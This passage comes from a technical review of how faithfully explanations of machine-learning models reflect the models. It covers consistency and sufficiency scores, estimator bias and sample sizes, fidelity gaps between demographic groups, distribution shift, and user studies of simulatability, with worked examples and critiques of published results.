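| GLocalX | Agreement with f and short rules | If-then rules only; tested on two classes | Hundreds or thousands of seconds |

*ExplainReduce* usually matched or beat the other methods on fidelity, but GLocalX was slightly ahead on a dataset of telescope observations. GLocalX also works with rules from LORE, which predicted less well than the linear explanations to begin with, so the paper draws no firm conclusion about the two methods.

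The differences in running time between selection algorithms matter less if generating the local explanations takes even longer. Ribeiro and colleagues needed up to three seconds to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees and about ten minutes for a large image classifier. At those speeds, 500 explanations would take up to 25 minutes for the forest and about three and a half days for the image classifier. Using a small initial pool, which was found to be enough, may therefore save more time than using a faster selection algorithm.

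## Do inputs that share an explanation get the same output?

The scores so far compare a surrogate's predictions with f's outputs, but some explanations, such as a highlighted word or a stored example, make no numerical prediction. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz score such explanations by checking whether f gives the same label to inputs that share an explanation.

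### Consistency and sufficiency

Suppose f names the habitat in a photograph, and one photograph gets the label "savannah" with the explanation "contains a zebra". Dasgupta and colleagues define two measures:

- **Consistency** is the probability that a random photograph with the explanation "contains a zebra" also gets the label "savannah".
- **Sufficiency** is the probability that a random photograph containing a zebra gets the label "savannah", whatever its own explanation is.

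Averaging either measure over all inputs gives one score for the whole set of explanations. The score depends on which inputs occur in practice, so it can differ between populations.

The two measures differ when more than one explanation applies to the same input. A photograph might show both a zebra and a baobab tree, while its explanation mentions only the tree. If f labels the photograph "forest", that label lowers the sufficiency of "contains a zebra" but not its consistency.

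Dasgupta and colleagues give an example from the Adult census data, where f predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. One rule was the explanation for 2,364 people in the test set, and f predicted a low income for all of them, so the rule's consistency was 1. But the rule applied to 7,438 people, and f predicted a high income for 389 of them, so its sufficiency was 0.95.

Sufficiency makes sense only if a reader can check whether an explanation applies to an input. LIME doesn't state which inputs its weights apply to, so Dasgupta and colleagues measure only its consistency, which is imperfect. In their example, a model returns 1 when two features have the same sign, so the inputs (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) get different labels. LIME gave both inputs the same explanation, with a weight of 0.44 for the second feature and none for the first.

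"Sufficiency" has another meaning in research on highlighted text. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* describes a measure of that name that deletes all the words outside the highlight and records how far f's score for its original label drops. A smaller drop is better. That measure alters a single input, whereas the one here compares different inputs.

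### A group of ten inputs

Suppose ten inputs share an explanation, and f labels eight of them "approve" and two "deny". For an "approve" input, a random member of the group has the same label with probability 0.8. For a "deny" input, the probability is 0.2. The average over the group is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Someone who knew only the explanation and always guessed "approve" would be right 80% of the time. Consistency is lower because it equals the success rate of someone who guesses randomly, saying "approve" 80% of the time and "deny" 20%. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the random guesser's error rate is between one and two times the majority guesser's. Here the error rates are 32% and 20%. A consistency of 0.68 therefore means that majority guessing is right between 68% and 84% of the time.

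Consistency, like label agreement, should be compared with a baseline. If f approves 80% of all inputs, giving every input the same explanation yields a consistency of 0.68. With two labels, the minimum is 0.5, which occurs when every group is evenly split between them.

Consistency is a poor measure for groups that share a formula. In the |x| example with the labels "large" and "small", the held-out inputs −2.5 and −0.5 share the formula −x but get different labels. The positive inputs share the formula x and also get different labels. Consistency is therefore 0.5, the lowest possible value, even though R² is 1. Consistency suits explanations that each correspond to a single label, as most rules do.

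### Decision trees and Anchors

When a decision tree serves as the explanation, each leaf is a group. No input falls into two leaves, so consistency and sufficiency are equal. Both can be written as

1 − Σ (share of inputs in the leaf) × (Gini index of the leaf)

The Gini index, a common measure of impurity, is the probability that two random members of a leaf have different labels. For the group of ten, it is 0.32. Many tree-growing algorithms choose splits that reduce this index, so if they use f's labels, they directly increase consistency on the training inputs. A tree normally predicts the majority label in each leaf, so its label agreement with f is usually higher than the consistency score, which Dasgupta and colleagues describe as the tree's accuracy in capturing f. For the group of ten, the label agreement would be 0.8.

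Sufficiency is closely related to precision, a measure that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, use to choose rules. An anchor is a rule that explains one prediction, for example "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts positive sentiment". The precision of a rule A for an input x is

P(f(z) = f(x), given that A applies to z)

where z is a random variant of x. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95 and prefer rules that apply widely. Their method starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It compares candidate conditions by running f on random variants, and tests the closest contenders most often. Precision is therefore an estimate. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that nobody can calculate it exactly in general, even for text.

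If z comes from the same distribution as real inputs, sufficiency equals the average precision of the anchors. In *Anchors*, however, z is often artificial. One of its models answers questions about a photograph of a dog. For the question "What animal is featured in this picture?", the anchor was the word "What", because the model also answered "dog" to variants such as "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?". But the model answered "white" to "What color is the wall?". The anchor applies to this question too, so its sufficiency on real questions may be well below its precision on the variants.

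For tabular data, anchors are almost consistent by construction. If a rule must have a precision above 0.5, it can't be a valid anchor for both low-income and high-income predictions, except through sampling error. Sufficiency is therefore the more informative measure. In the census example, the first rule came from a run that required a precision of 0.5. Raising this to 0.95 produced a narrower rule with a sufficiency of 0.98, but only 53 people had it as their explanation.

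### Estimating the scores from a sample

Let Nᵢ be the number of sampled inputs that share the explanation of xᵢ, and Mᵢ the number of these that also share its label. Both counts include xᵢ itself. The estimate of consistency for n sampled inputs is

(1/n) Σ (Mᵢ − 1) / (Nᵢ − 1)

with 0 in place of any term where Nᵢ is 1. For sufficiency, Nᵢ counts all the inputs to which the explanation applies.

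Subtracting 1 avoids comparing an input with itself. In the group of ten, the eight "approve" inputs each score 7/9 and the two "deny" inputs each score 1/9, so the average, which is the estimate, is 0.64. The definition gave 0.68 because it allows a random draw to return the same input, which matters only in small groups.

The estimate is biased downward. An explanation that occurs once in the sample contributes 0, even if it is always right, because no other sampled input shares it. An explanation that never occurs in the sample can't be assessed. On average, the estimate equals the true score with each explanation's contribution multiplied by the probability of seeing it again among the other n − 1 inputs. With 400 equally common explanations and 400 sampled inputs, this probability is 63%.

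Dasgupta and colleagues give this bound:

mean squared error ≤ 4/n + (Σ p · exp(−(n − 1)q))²

The sum runs over the explanations. For each explanation, p is the share of inputs that have it as their explanation and q is the share to which it applies, so p equals q for the consistency measure. The first term bounds the random variation between samples, and the second bounds the squared bias.

The first term is not reliable for sufficiency. Its proof assumes that replacing one sampled input changes the estimate by at most 4/n, which can be false. Suppose the first 999 inputs in a sample of 1,000 share a label, and each has its own rule that applies only to that input and the last one. Changing the last input's label can then move the estimate from almost 1 to almost 0.

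### How many inputs are enough?

Dasgupta and colleagues derive a sufficient sample size from their bound. The mean squared error is at most ε if

n ≥ (number of explanations) × (12/ε) × log(3/ε)

For ε = 0.05, this gives about 3,900 inputs for 4 groups and 393,000 for 400 groups. Because ε is a squared error, 0.05 allows a typical error of about 0.22, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical error of 0.05 requires ε = 0.0025.

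These sample sizes are sufficient but much larger than necessary. For consistency, the same bound shows that much smaller samples are enough. The product p · exp(−(n − 1)p) is at most about 0.37/(n − 1) for any p, so with K explanations the bias is at most about 0.37K/(n − 1).

| Number of explanations | Typical error | Inputs, published formula | Inputs, tighter calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.22 | 3,900 | 80 |
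| 400 | 0.22 | 393,000 | 700 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 136,000 | 1,600 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 13.6 million | 3,850 |

The number of groups still matters, but much less than the published formula suggests. It matters more if we want a separate score for each group, because each group then needs about 100 inputs to keep the standard error of its score at or below 0.05. If the groups are equally common, that means 400 inputs for four groups and 40,000 inputs for 400 groups.

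### What the experiments found

Dasgupta and colleagues first tested four ways of highlighting words in film reviews. The model was linear and used only which words occurred in a review. They averaged the scores over five samples of 1,000 reviews:

| Highlighted text | Consistency | Sufficiency | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Anchor | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
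| First word | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Every word | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Highlighting every word has a true consistency and sufficiency of 1, since two reviews with the same words must get the same label. It scores 0 on both because no two reviews in the samples had the same words. Highlighting the first word scores 0.37 on consistency, which is also below its true value, because consistency is at least 0.5 when there are only two labels.

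The paper defines uniqueness as the share of reviews with a unique explanation. This definition can't be right for the first row. If half of the explanations occurred only once, they would contribute 0 and consistency could not exceed 0.5. The column probably shows the number of different explanations divided by the number of reviews.

In the second experiment, each decision tree served as both the model and its own explanation, so the true scores were again 1. The six trees had between 64 and 2,048 leaves. The estimate for the smallest tree was accurate with very few inputs, but the estimate for the largest needed 4,300 inputs to reach 0.9. The published formula requires about 14 million inputs for an error of 0.1 with 2,048 explanations, while the tighter calculation requires about 7,700.

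The third experiment used SHAP, whose weights for an input add up to f's output minus a constant. Two inputs with identical weights must therefore have identical outputs, which makes the true consistency 1. But exact weights hardly ever repeat, so Dasgupta and colleagues tried several ways of making them coarser:

| Data | Exact weights | One decimal place | Signs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
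| Chess | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Avila manuscripts | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Bank marketing | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Census income | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Forest cover | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

No method was best on every dataset. Rounding changes what the score measures, because inputs with the same rounded weights can have different outputs. A high score means little if the rounding is too coarse. LIME's weights, rounded to one decimal place, scored 0.87 on the bank data, but very few distinct explanations remained. A model that gives the same output for 93% of inputs would also score 0.87 if every input had the same explanation.

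### Explanations that never repeat

If every input in the sample has a different explanation, no estimator can help. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this with an infinite set of inputs, half labelled 1 and half labelled −1, and two explainers:

- The first gives every input its own explanation. Its consistency is 1.
- The second pairs each input labelled 1 with an input labelled −1 and gives both the same explanation, which no other pair has. Its consistency is 0.5.

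A finite random sample has zero probability of containing both members of a pair. In either case, the evaluator sees explanations that never repeat, so they cannot use the data to distinguish the perfect explainer from the bad one. The same holds for sufficiency if an explanation applies only to the inputs that receive it.

This result does not apply when the evaluator can choose the inputs. If an explanation is a rule, the evaluator can create inputs that satisfy it and run f on them, as Anchors does, but these inputs may not resemble real ones.

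Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, point out that consistency only compares inputs with identical explanations. They study explanations that each consist of a region and a simple classifier, and measure how often the classifier disagrees with f inside that region. This measure also works for formulas shared by several inputs, which consistency misjudges. Their auditor receives a random sample of inputs, each with f's label and its explanation, and estimates how many explanations have too high an error rate in their own region.

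Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the amount of data an audit needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of inputs in the smallest region. That share can be tiny. In an example with data on three concentric spheres, a linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either mislabels at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, this is less than a billionth. Group explanations with large regions are easier to audit. But Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider passing an audit necessary but not sufficient for trusting the provider, whose explanations could match f closely and still mislead people in some other way.

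### Later uses and criticisms

*DISCRET* (Wu, Keoliya and colleagues, 2024) applies both measures to models that estimate how much a treatment would change a person's outcome. Its method writes a rule for each person, finds the records that match the rule and calculates the estimate from them, so people with the same rule get the same estimate. The method's consistency was between 0.79 and 1.00 on six datasets, while LORE's rules for a black-box model scored 0.000 on all six. Wu and colleagues conclude that explanations added to a finished model are rarely faithful.

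The zeros do not support this conclusion. Wu and colleagues call the estimator unbiased, but it gives 0 to any rule that occurs only once. On data about premature infants, LORE's sufficiency was 0.32, so its rules did apply to other infants, whose own rules were different. LORE may have given almost every infant a different rule. On the satellite images from Uganda, its sufficiency was higher than the new method's, at 0.27 compared with 0.10.

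Other authors have changed the definitions. Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, treats an explanation as applying to another input if the two inputs' explanations are similar enough. Under this definition, "Contains a zebra" might not apply to a photograph of a zebra whose explanation mentions only a baobab tree. Dembinsky and colleagues describe sufficiency similarly. This version of sufficiency is closer to consistency, but it accepts explanations that are similar as well as identical. Quantus also marks lower consistency scores as better, although it defines consistency as a probability of agreement.

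A more basic problem is that an explanation can score well by encoding the label. If every savannah photograph gets the explanation "contains grass" and every forest photograph gets "contains sky", consistency is 1, even if nearly all the photographs contain both. Sufficiency is lower, because "contains grass" also applies to nearly all the forest photographs. But an explanation that only restates f's output gets a perfect score on both measures. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) calls such an explanation trivial, because it rules out no models beyond those the output already rules out.

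*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates the problem on EVAL-X, a related test in which a second model predicts the label from the highlighted words. The paper chose words associated with the label that the original model had predicted, and used nothing else from that model. With 10 to 100 highlighted words, these explanations scored above the cutoff meant to detect encoding.

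### Fewer groups

Replacing many groups with a few makes consistency easier to estimate, but it can't increase the true value. Suppose two groups contain shares a and b of all inputs, and label y makes up a proportion p_y of the first and r_y of the second. Merging them lowers consistency by

ab/(a + b) · Σ (p_y − r_y)²

with the sum over the labels. The loss is zero only if both groups have the same mix of labels. For example, if f approves 80% of one half of the inputs and 60% of the other, consistency is 0.60 with two groups and 0.58 with one.

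Merging explanations can still raise the estimate. Suppose 400 equally common explanations are perfectly consistent, and merging them into four groups lowers their true consistency to 0.90. With 400 sampled inputs, the average estimate is 0.63 before merging and 0.90 after it, so the merged set wrongly looks more consistent. With 4,000 inputs, the estimates are 1.00 and 0.90, and the ranking is correct.

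The share of sampled inputs whose explanation occurred only once is therefore worth reporting. Each of these inputs contributes 0 to the estimate, but its true contribution could be anything up to 1. Adding their share to the estimate gives an upper limit, apart from sampling error. For the explanations that highlighted every word, the range would be from 0 to 1.

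## Can a good average hide inputs that are explained badly?

Suppose an explanation agrees with f on 98% of 900 inputs but on only 70% of another 100. Its fidelity over all 1,000 inputs is

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.952

The explanation disagrees with the model f on 48 inputs, and 30 of them belong to the small group. Someone who knew only the average would expect about five disagreements in that group.

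The average limits how low a group's agreement can be. If overall agreement is F, a group that makes up a share s of the inputs has an agreement of at least 1 − (1 − F)/s. With F at 0.952, the minimum is 0.52 for a tenth of the inputs, but a group with less than 4.8% of the inputs could have no agreement.

A higher average therefore limits how large the gaps can be. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested language models that turn SHAP values into text. It found 19 disparities between social groups, but none occurred in the two models whose texts matched the SHAP values best. Smaller models made mistakes where a feature's effect was surprising. In credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour.

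### Fidelity gaps between demographic groups

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, define fidelity as the average of L(f(x), g(x)) over the test inputs, where L is usually label agreement. They also use the mean signed error and AUROC, the probability that g ranks a random input that f labels positive above one that f labels negative. They measure gaps in two ways:

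- the maximum gap from the average, which is overall fidelity minus the fidelity of the worst group
- the mean gap between groups, which is the absolute difference in fidelity averaged over all pairs of groups

In the opening example, these are 25.2 and 28 percentage points.

The experiments used four datasets: incomes of 48,842 people (Adult), bar exam results of 20,427 law students, deaths among 21,139 intensive-care patients, and reoffending among 6,150 defendants. The groups were the two sexes for incomes and intensive care, two racial groups for reoffending, and five for the bar exam. No model used the group as a feature. For each dataset, f was either a logistic regression or a small neural network. The local explanations came from LIME and SHAP. The global surrogates were a shallow decision tree and a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature.

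The table shows the gaps in label agreement for the neural networks, in percentage points. The first number is the maximum gap from the average and the second is the mean gap between groups.

| Data | LIME | GAM | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6.9 / 20.6 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 1.1 / 3.4 |
| Bar exam | 21.4 / 12.2 | 13.5 / 7.3 | 11.5 / 7.4 |
| Intensive care | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.2 / 2.2 | 1.1 / 2.0 |
| Reoffending | 0.9 / 2.4 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 2.3 |

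For the logistic regressions, no gap exceeded 4.5 points.

Either measure can hide a problem that the other shows. On the bar exam data, averaging over ten pairs of groups dilutes the poor result of the worst group. With only two groups, the gap from the average equals the gap between the groups times the better group's share of the data. For LIME on the income data, these gaps are 6.9 and 20.6, so the better group makes up about a third of the data. The men, who make up the other two thirds, got the worse explanations. For the global surrogates, the largest group had the worst result in 7 of 16 cases, which an audit that checks only minorities would miss.

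SHAP had no gaps when it used all the features, because its weights then necessarily add up to f's output at the explained input, which is where Balagopalan and colleagues scored it. Gaps appeared when SHAP had to use fewer features. LIME's scores also come from explanations made for each test input, so they don't measure generalized fidelity. The scores for the GAM and the tree do measure it, because each model is a single surrogate for all new inputs.

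The signed error matters to anyone who uses the surrogate to judge whether f treats groups equally. Suppose f approves 60% of men and 50% of women, while the surrogate wrongly denies 5% of men and wrongly approves 5% of women. Agreement is 95% for both sexes, but the surrogate approves 55% of each, so the 10-point difference disappears. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate's error in the difference in approval rates equals the difference between the groups' mean signed errors.

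### Attempts to close the gaps

For LIME, they tried Just Train Twice, which fits a first surrogate, finds the perturbed inputs it gets wrong, and fits a second surrogate that gives those inputs more weight. With neural networks, this reduced the AUROC gaps on three of the four datasets but not on the reoffending data. Gaps of one to two points remained in some cases, and only the improvement on the income data was statistically significant, at the lenient 10% level. For the tree, they repeated examples from smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This didn't help on most datasets, and it made the gap clearly larger for the logistic regression on the intensive-care data.

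Whether a remedy works can depend on the measure. On the bar exam data, making f fairer reduced the difference between racial groups in predicted pass rates from 14 to 9 points. The tree's mean gap in label agreement fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but its AUROC gap rose from 5.8 to 7.0. On the intensive care data, using only ten features that reveal little about a patient's sex reduced the gaps in label agreement to between 0 and 0.6 points, but AUROC gaps of up to 6.6 points remained.

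An explanation that agrees with the model 70% of the time for every group has a gap of zero, so closing the gap is not a sufficient goal. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that maximising the fidelity of the worst group may be better.

### The simulated effect on decisions

To estimate the practical harm, they simulated an admissions officer who sees f's prediction of whether an applicant will pass the bar exam, along with an explanation. The officer's chance of a correct decision depends on both:

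| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| f is right | 0.928 | 0.90 |
| f is wrong | 0.650 | 0.68 |

They kept average fidelity at 85% and varied the maximum gap from 0 to 15 points. Larger gaps led to larger differences in decision accuracy between men and women. They estimate that with 60,000 applicants a year, unequal explanations would cause more than 200 wrong decisions.

The effect is small for any one applicant. If f is right 95% of the time, a group with 70% good explanations gets about 0.8 percentage points fewer correct decisions than a group with 100%. The effect also depends on assumptions. The numbers for good explanations come from a study in which people judged beer reviews, but Balagopalan and colleagues chose the numbers for poor explanations themselves. If they had assumed that poor explanations do no harm when f is right, the effect would have reversed.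 They acknowledge that only studies with real users can confirm the result.

### Alternatives to the average

The fidelity of the worst group is the most direct alternative to the average, but it is noisy. Suppose ten groups all have a true fidelity of 0.90, and the test set contains 100 inputs from each. The standard error for each group is 0.03, so sampling error alone will make the worst group score about 0.85 on average, about 0.09 below the best.

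Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common measures of disparity are too high on average for this reason. They study model accuracy, but the argument applies equally to fidelity. When disparity is measured as the variance between groups, the excess equals the average sampling variance, so it can be subtracted. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, adds more noise of the same kind, so Lum and colleagues subtract that too. On the Adult data, the usual measures indicated significant disparities between groups, but the corrected one did not.

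Reliable comparisons need large groups. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.05 between groups, when fidelity is around 0.90, takes about 560 inputs per group. In *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, the median subgroup had 308 held-out patients. Some combinations of race and sex in the Adult dataset have fewer than 50 members. For text, *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses pairs of sentences that differ only in words such as "she" and "he", so differences in content don't distort the comparison.

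Computing the minimum fidelity over explanations requires no demographic data. Li and colleagues prefer it to the average because their medical applications require a minimum standard of care, though they lost much of their coverage by using it. The minimum is also unstable, since one explanation with few test inputs can determine it. If 20 explanations all have a true fidelity of 0.90 and 50 test inputs each, the lowest score will average about 0.82. The minimum also doesn't reveal a group of badly explained inputs within one explanation. If all 1,000 inputs in the opening example share an explanation, the minimum is still 0.952.

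A full distribution of errors doesn't require demographic groups or a single summary number. It could show, for example, that half of the errors are below 0.01 but 3% are above 0.5. The middle of the distribution is stable even in small samples, but the tail is not. If none of 300 test inputs has an error above some limit, the true share above it could still be about 1%. The distribution doesn't show whose errors are large, so it is most useful when plotted separately for each explanation or known population.

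### Which population does the score describe?

If the small group in the opening example grows from a tenth to half of the inputs, fidelity falls from 0.952 to 0.84, although neither f nor the explanation has changed. Burger writes the overall error as an average of the errors in separate regions, weighted by each region's share of the test inputs. In the neural-network experiment, the squared error was 0.109 close to the explained points, 0.084 at middle distances and 0.044 further out. The overall error was 0.054 because 78% of the samples were in the outer region. With equal weights, it would have been 0.079.

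The best method can also change with the mix of inputs. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* randomly split the Adult test data into two populations. The first got three quarters of one income class and one quarter of the other, and the second got the rest. Anchors had the highest estimated consistency in the first population, at 0.934, and SHAP had the highest in the second, at 0.885.

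The paper's text and figure caption disagree about which income class went mostly to which population. Since about three quarters of the people in Adult have low incomes, one population must be roughly 90% low-income and the other evenly divided. Giving everyone the same explanation would score about 0.82 in the first and 0.50 in the second, so scores should differ between the two. The change in which method ranks first is more interesting, but it concerns SHAP values rounded to one decimal place. The exact values are perfectly consistent in any population. The experiment is therefore good evidence that measured rankings depend on the population, but weaker evidence about the methods themselves.

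If only the mix of known groups changes, reweighting the old group scores is enough to update the average. This doesn't work if the inputs within the groups change too. Eshbaugh trained the house-price models only on the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's R² held up in the top tenth but fell from about 0.65 to 0.289 in the lowest tenth. Eshbaugh concludes that the network behaves less linearly there, although less variation in its outputs could also explain part of the drop.

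### Surrogates for shifted data

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, try to prepare surrogates for such changes. Their method, ROPE, looks for the surrogate g that minimises

average over x of max over δ of loss(g(x + δ), f(x + δ))

Here δ is a change to the input. ROPE limits both the change to any one feature and the total change. For a linear surrogate, each training step approximates the worst δ for an input and adjusts g to reduce the error there. For rules, ROPE tries a random sample of changes. If the resulting average is at most ε, then changing one feature by a permitted amount moves g and f by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average.

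They built explanations of a neural network on data from one US state, school district or county, and tested them on data from another. The table shows label agreement on the training data and then on the shifted data:

| Explanation | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, selected explanations | 0.79, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.57 | 0.81, 0.69 |
| SHAP, selected explanations | 0.76, 0.66 | 0.67, 0.59 | 0.83, 0.68 |
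| MUSE | 0.75, 0.59 | 0.66, 0.51 | 0.79, 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61, 0.59 | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.70, 0.68 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression per cluster | 0.79, 0.74 | 0.70, 0.69 | 0.82, 0.76 |

The single logistic regression's agreement drops the least, but only because it was low from the start. Using several regressions gives higher agreement on both kinds of data. Lakkaraju and colleagues don't compare them with ordinary regressions fitted to the same clusters, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from preparing for shifts. The drops also overstate the effect of the shift, because they are measured from scores on the data used to build the explanations.

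*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) proved an upper bound on how much faithfulness an explainer can lose when the input distribution shifts, and the bound grows with the size of the shift. In its tests on two language models, text from a different period caused the smallest loss, and text from a new domain or adversarial text caused larger losses. These explainers use the models' internal activations, so the bound doesn't apply directly to surrogates of a black box.

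None of these methods removes the need to measure fidelity again on the population where people will use the explanation.

### Small populations in merged groups

Merging groups makes these problems worse because a formula fitted to everyone mostly follows the largest population. Suppose f returns x for a large population and −x for a small one, and x has mean 0 and variance 1 in both. Two formulas can describe f perfectly. A single least-squares formula gives these results:

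| Share of the small population | Slope | R², everyone | R², large population | R², small population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.96 | −2.24 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | −2.92 |

The smaller the population, the better the average looks and the worse the explanation is for its members.

Fixing the number of groups has a similar effect. In this setting, merging populations with shares a and b whose slopes differ by d adds ab/(a + b) · d² to the overall squared error. Suppose two populations have shares of 49.5% each and a third has 1%, but only two explanations are allowed. The method with the lowest overall error will merge the small population with a large one, unless the gap between the small population's slope and the nearer large one's is more than about five times the gap between the two large ones.

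As with groups of equal size, merging can still help a small population whose own data are noisy. If the population has ten observations with a variance of 1, merging it with 990 observations from another population lowers its error as long as the two populations' levels differ by less than about 0.32.

Choosing the smallest number of groups that scores within one standard error of the best can easily overlook such a population. In the last row of the table, going from two explanations to one lowers R² by only 0.04. A test set of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none from the 1% population, and then the merged formula would score almost 1. It is therefore worth checking fidelity separately for every known population, with extra test inputs from the small ones, before accepting fewer groups.

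## Can people or language models predict the model from these explanations?

The fidelity scores so far come from a program that applies the assignment rule and does the arithmetic without mistakes, but people are less reliable. To predict a car's mileage from the four formulas of Gao and colleagues, a person has to decide which group the car belongs to, multiply several attributes by their weights and add up the results. Simulatability measures how well readers can predict f's outputs from the explanations. The experimenter gives readers the explanations and some new inputs, asks them what f will return, and compares their answers with f's outputs.

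A high score means little on its own, because readers can often guess what a model will do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* therefore defines simulatability as a difference:

accuracy of predictions made with explanations − accuracy of predictions made without them

The readers in that thesis are two language models trained to imitate a third, one with explanations and one without. With people, an experimenter can give explanations to only half of the participants, or ask everyone to predict both before and after seeing explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the second design. It needs fewer people, but readers may also predict better the second time because they have practiced.

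Simulatability can be lower or higher than calculated fidelity. Suppose a surrogate gives the same label as f for 90% of inputs, and a reader who tries to apply the surrogate works out its label correctly 80% of the time. If there are two labels and the errors are unrelated, the reader agrees with f on

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

of the inputs. But a reader who understands the task may ignore a poor surrogate and predict f better without it.

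### Four clusters and ten loan applications

Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues tested MAME, their method of merging local explanations into a tree, with 30 data scientists from three technology companies. The participants played loan officers using a random forest that estimated, from 22 financial features, the probability that an applicant would repay a loan. Each participant saw four clusters of applicants with their explanations. Ten people saw clusters from MAME, ten from SP-LIME and ten from Two Step, without knowing which method they had. Each participant then matched ten loan applications to the clusters and guessed the forest's output for each application.

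| Method | Mean squared error of the guesses | Correct clusters out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MAME | 0.033 | 7.5 |
| SP-LIME | 0.110 | 2.9 |
| Two Step | 0.109 | 0.7 |

MAME's lead over each of the other methods is statistically significant on both measures. Readers of its explanations were typically off by about 0.18 in probability, compared with about 0.33 for readers of the other methods' explanations.

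Guessing at random among four clusters would be right 2.5 times out of ten on average. Readers of SP-LIME's explanations did little better, and readers of Two Step's did much worse. Something in Two Step's explanations must have led its readers to the wrong clusters, because they scored so far below chance.

Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues conclude that non-experts can use MAME's explanations to understand a model quickly and predict it reasonably well. However, no participants worked without an explanation, and answering 0.5 every time might have done just as well. That would give a squared error of about 0.083 if the forest's ten outputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is better than SP-LIME's or Two Step's, and about 0.03 if they were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, which is slightly better than MAME's. The study is good evidence that MAME's explanations were easier to use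 than the others, but it can't show whether any of them helped.

It also doesn't show how much of the error came from choosing the wrong cluster and how much from misjudging the output within the right one. Comparing the guesses for correctly and incorrectly matched applications would help separate the two.

### Five readers and 25 answers

Gao and colleagues hired five native English speakers to test GIME, which learns formulas and regions together. Every reader used every method, in random order and without knowing which was which. For each method, they matched five test inputs to explanations and predicted f's outputs. This makes 25 answers per method on each dataset, and the reported accuracies correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

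| Method | Film reviews, explanation | Film reviews, output | Cars, explanation | Cars, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPLE | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Explain-then-cluster | 19 | 17 | – | – |
| MAME | – | – | 20 | 19 |
| Cluster-then-explain | 17 | 16 | 21 | 19 |
| GIME | 23 | 21 | 24 | 23 |

For film reviews, GIME's accuracy on the outputs is 0.84 and MAPLE's is 0.76, a difference of two answers. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 0.11, which is larger than the difference. GIME leads its closest competitor in all four comparisons, but by less than two standard errors each time.

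The matching result is more impressive. Readers of GIME's explanations were right in 23 of 25 attempts, while random matching would be right about once if they chose among the same 20 explanations as in the main experiments. This supports the claim that a short list of features can describe a region well enough for people to recognise its members.

The predictions are harder to interpret because this study also didn't test readers without explanations. One film review says "the plot is ridiculous and the characters are horrible". Readers can guess from this alone that a good sentiment classifier will label the review negative, so people with no explanation might have matched or beaten GIME's 84%. With MAPLE, readers predicted the output correctly more often than they matched the review to the right explanation, so at least one correct prediction came with the wrong explanation.

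Ordinary knowledge helps less with the cars, since few people can guess a particular regression model's output. But the readers only had to choose one of four ranges, so a rough calculation was enough, and a random guess would be right a quarter of the time.

### Rules written in words

Readers can use explanations written in ordinary language without doing arithmetic. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, GloVE, that writes such rules for guardrail models, which are language models that label requests as harmful or harmless. GloVE starts with a local explanation for each request. For a question about building a weapon in the game Minecraft, this might be "harmful because of the weapon-making request, despite the video-game context". GloVE then groups similar concepts, uses a language model to name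 each group, and merges only the concepts that a separate check confirms imply the name. This produces a short list of rules for the whole guardrail.

In a user study, 18 of the researchers' colleagues predicted a guardrail's labels for ten requests from XSTest, a dataset designed to reveal exaggerated caution. Some received GloVE's rules, and the others received rules from GELPE, which fits a decision tree to important words. Those with GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time, and those with GELPE's rules were right 58% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, and if the groups were the same size, it amounts to about two answers in 90.

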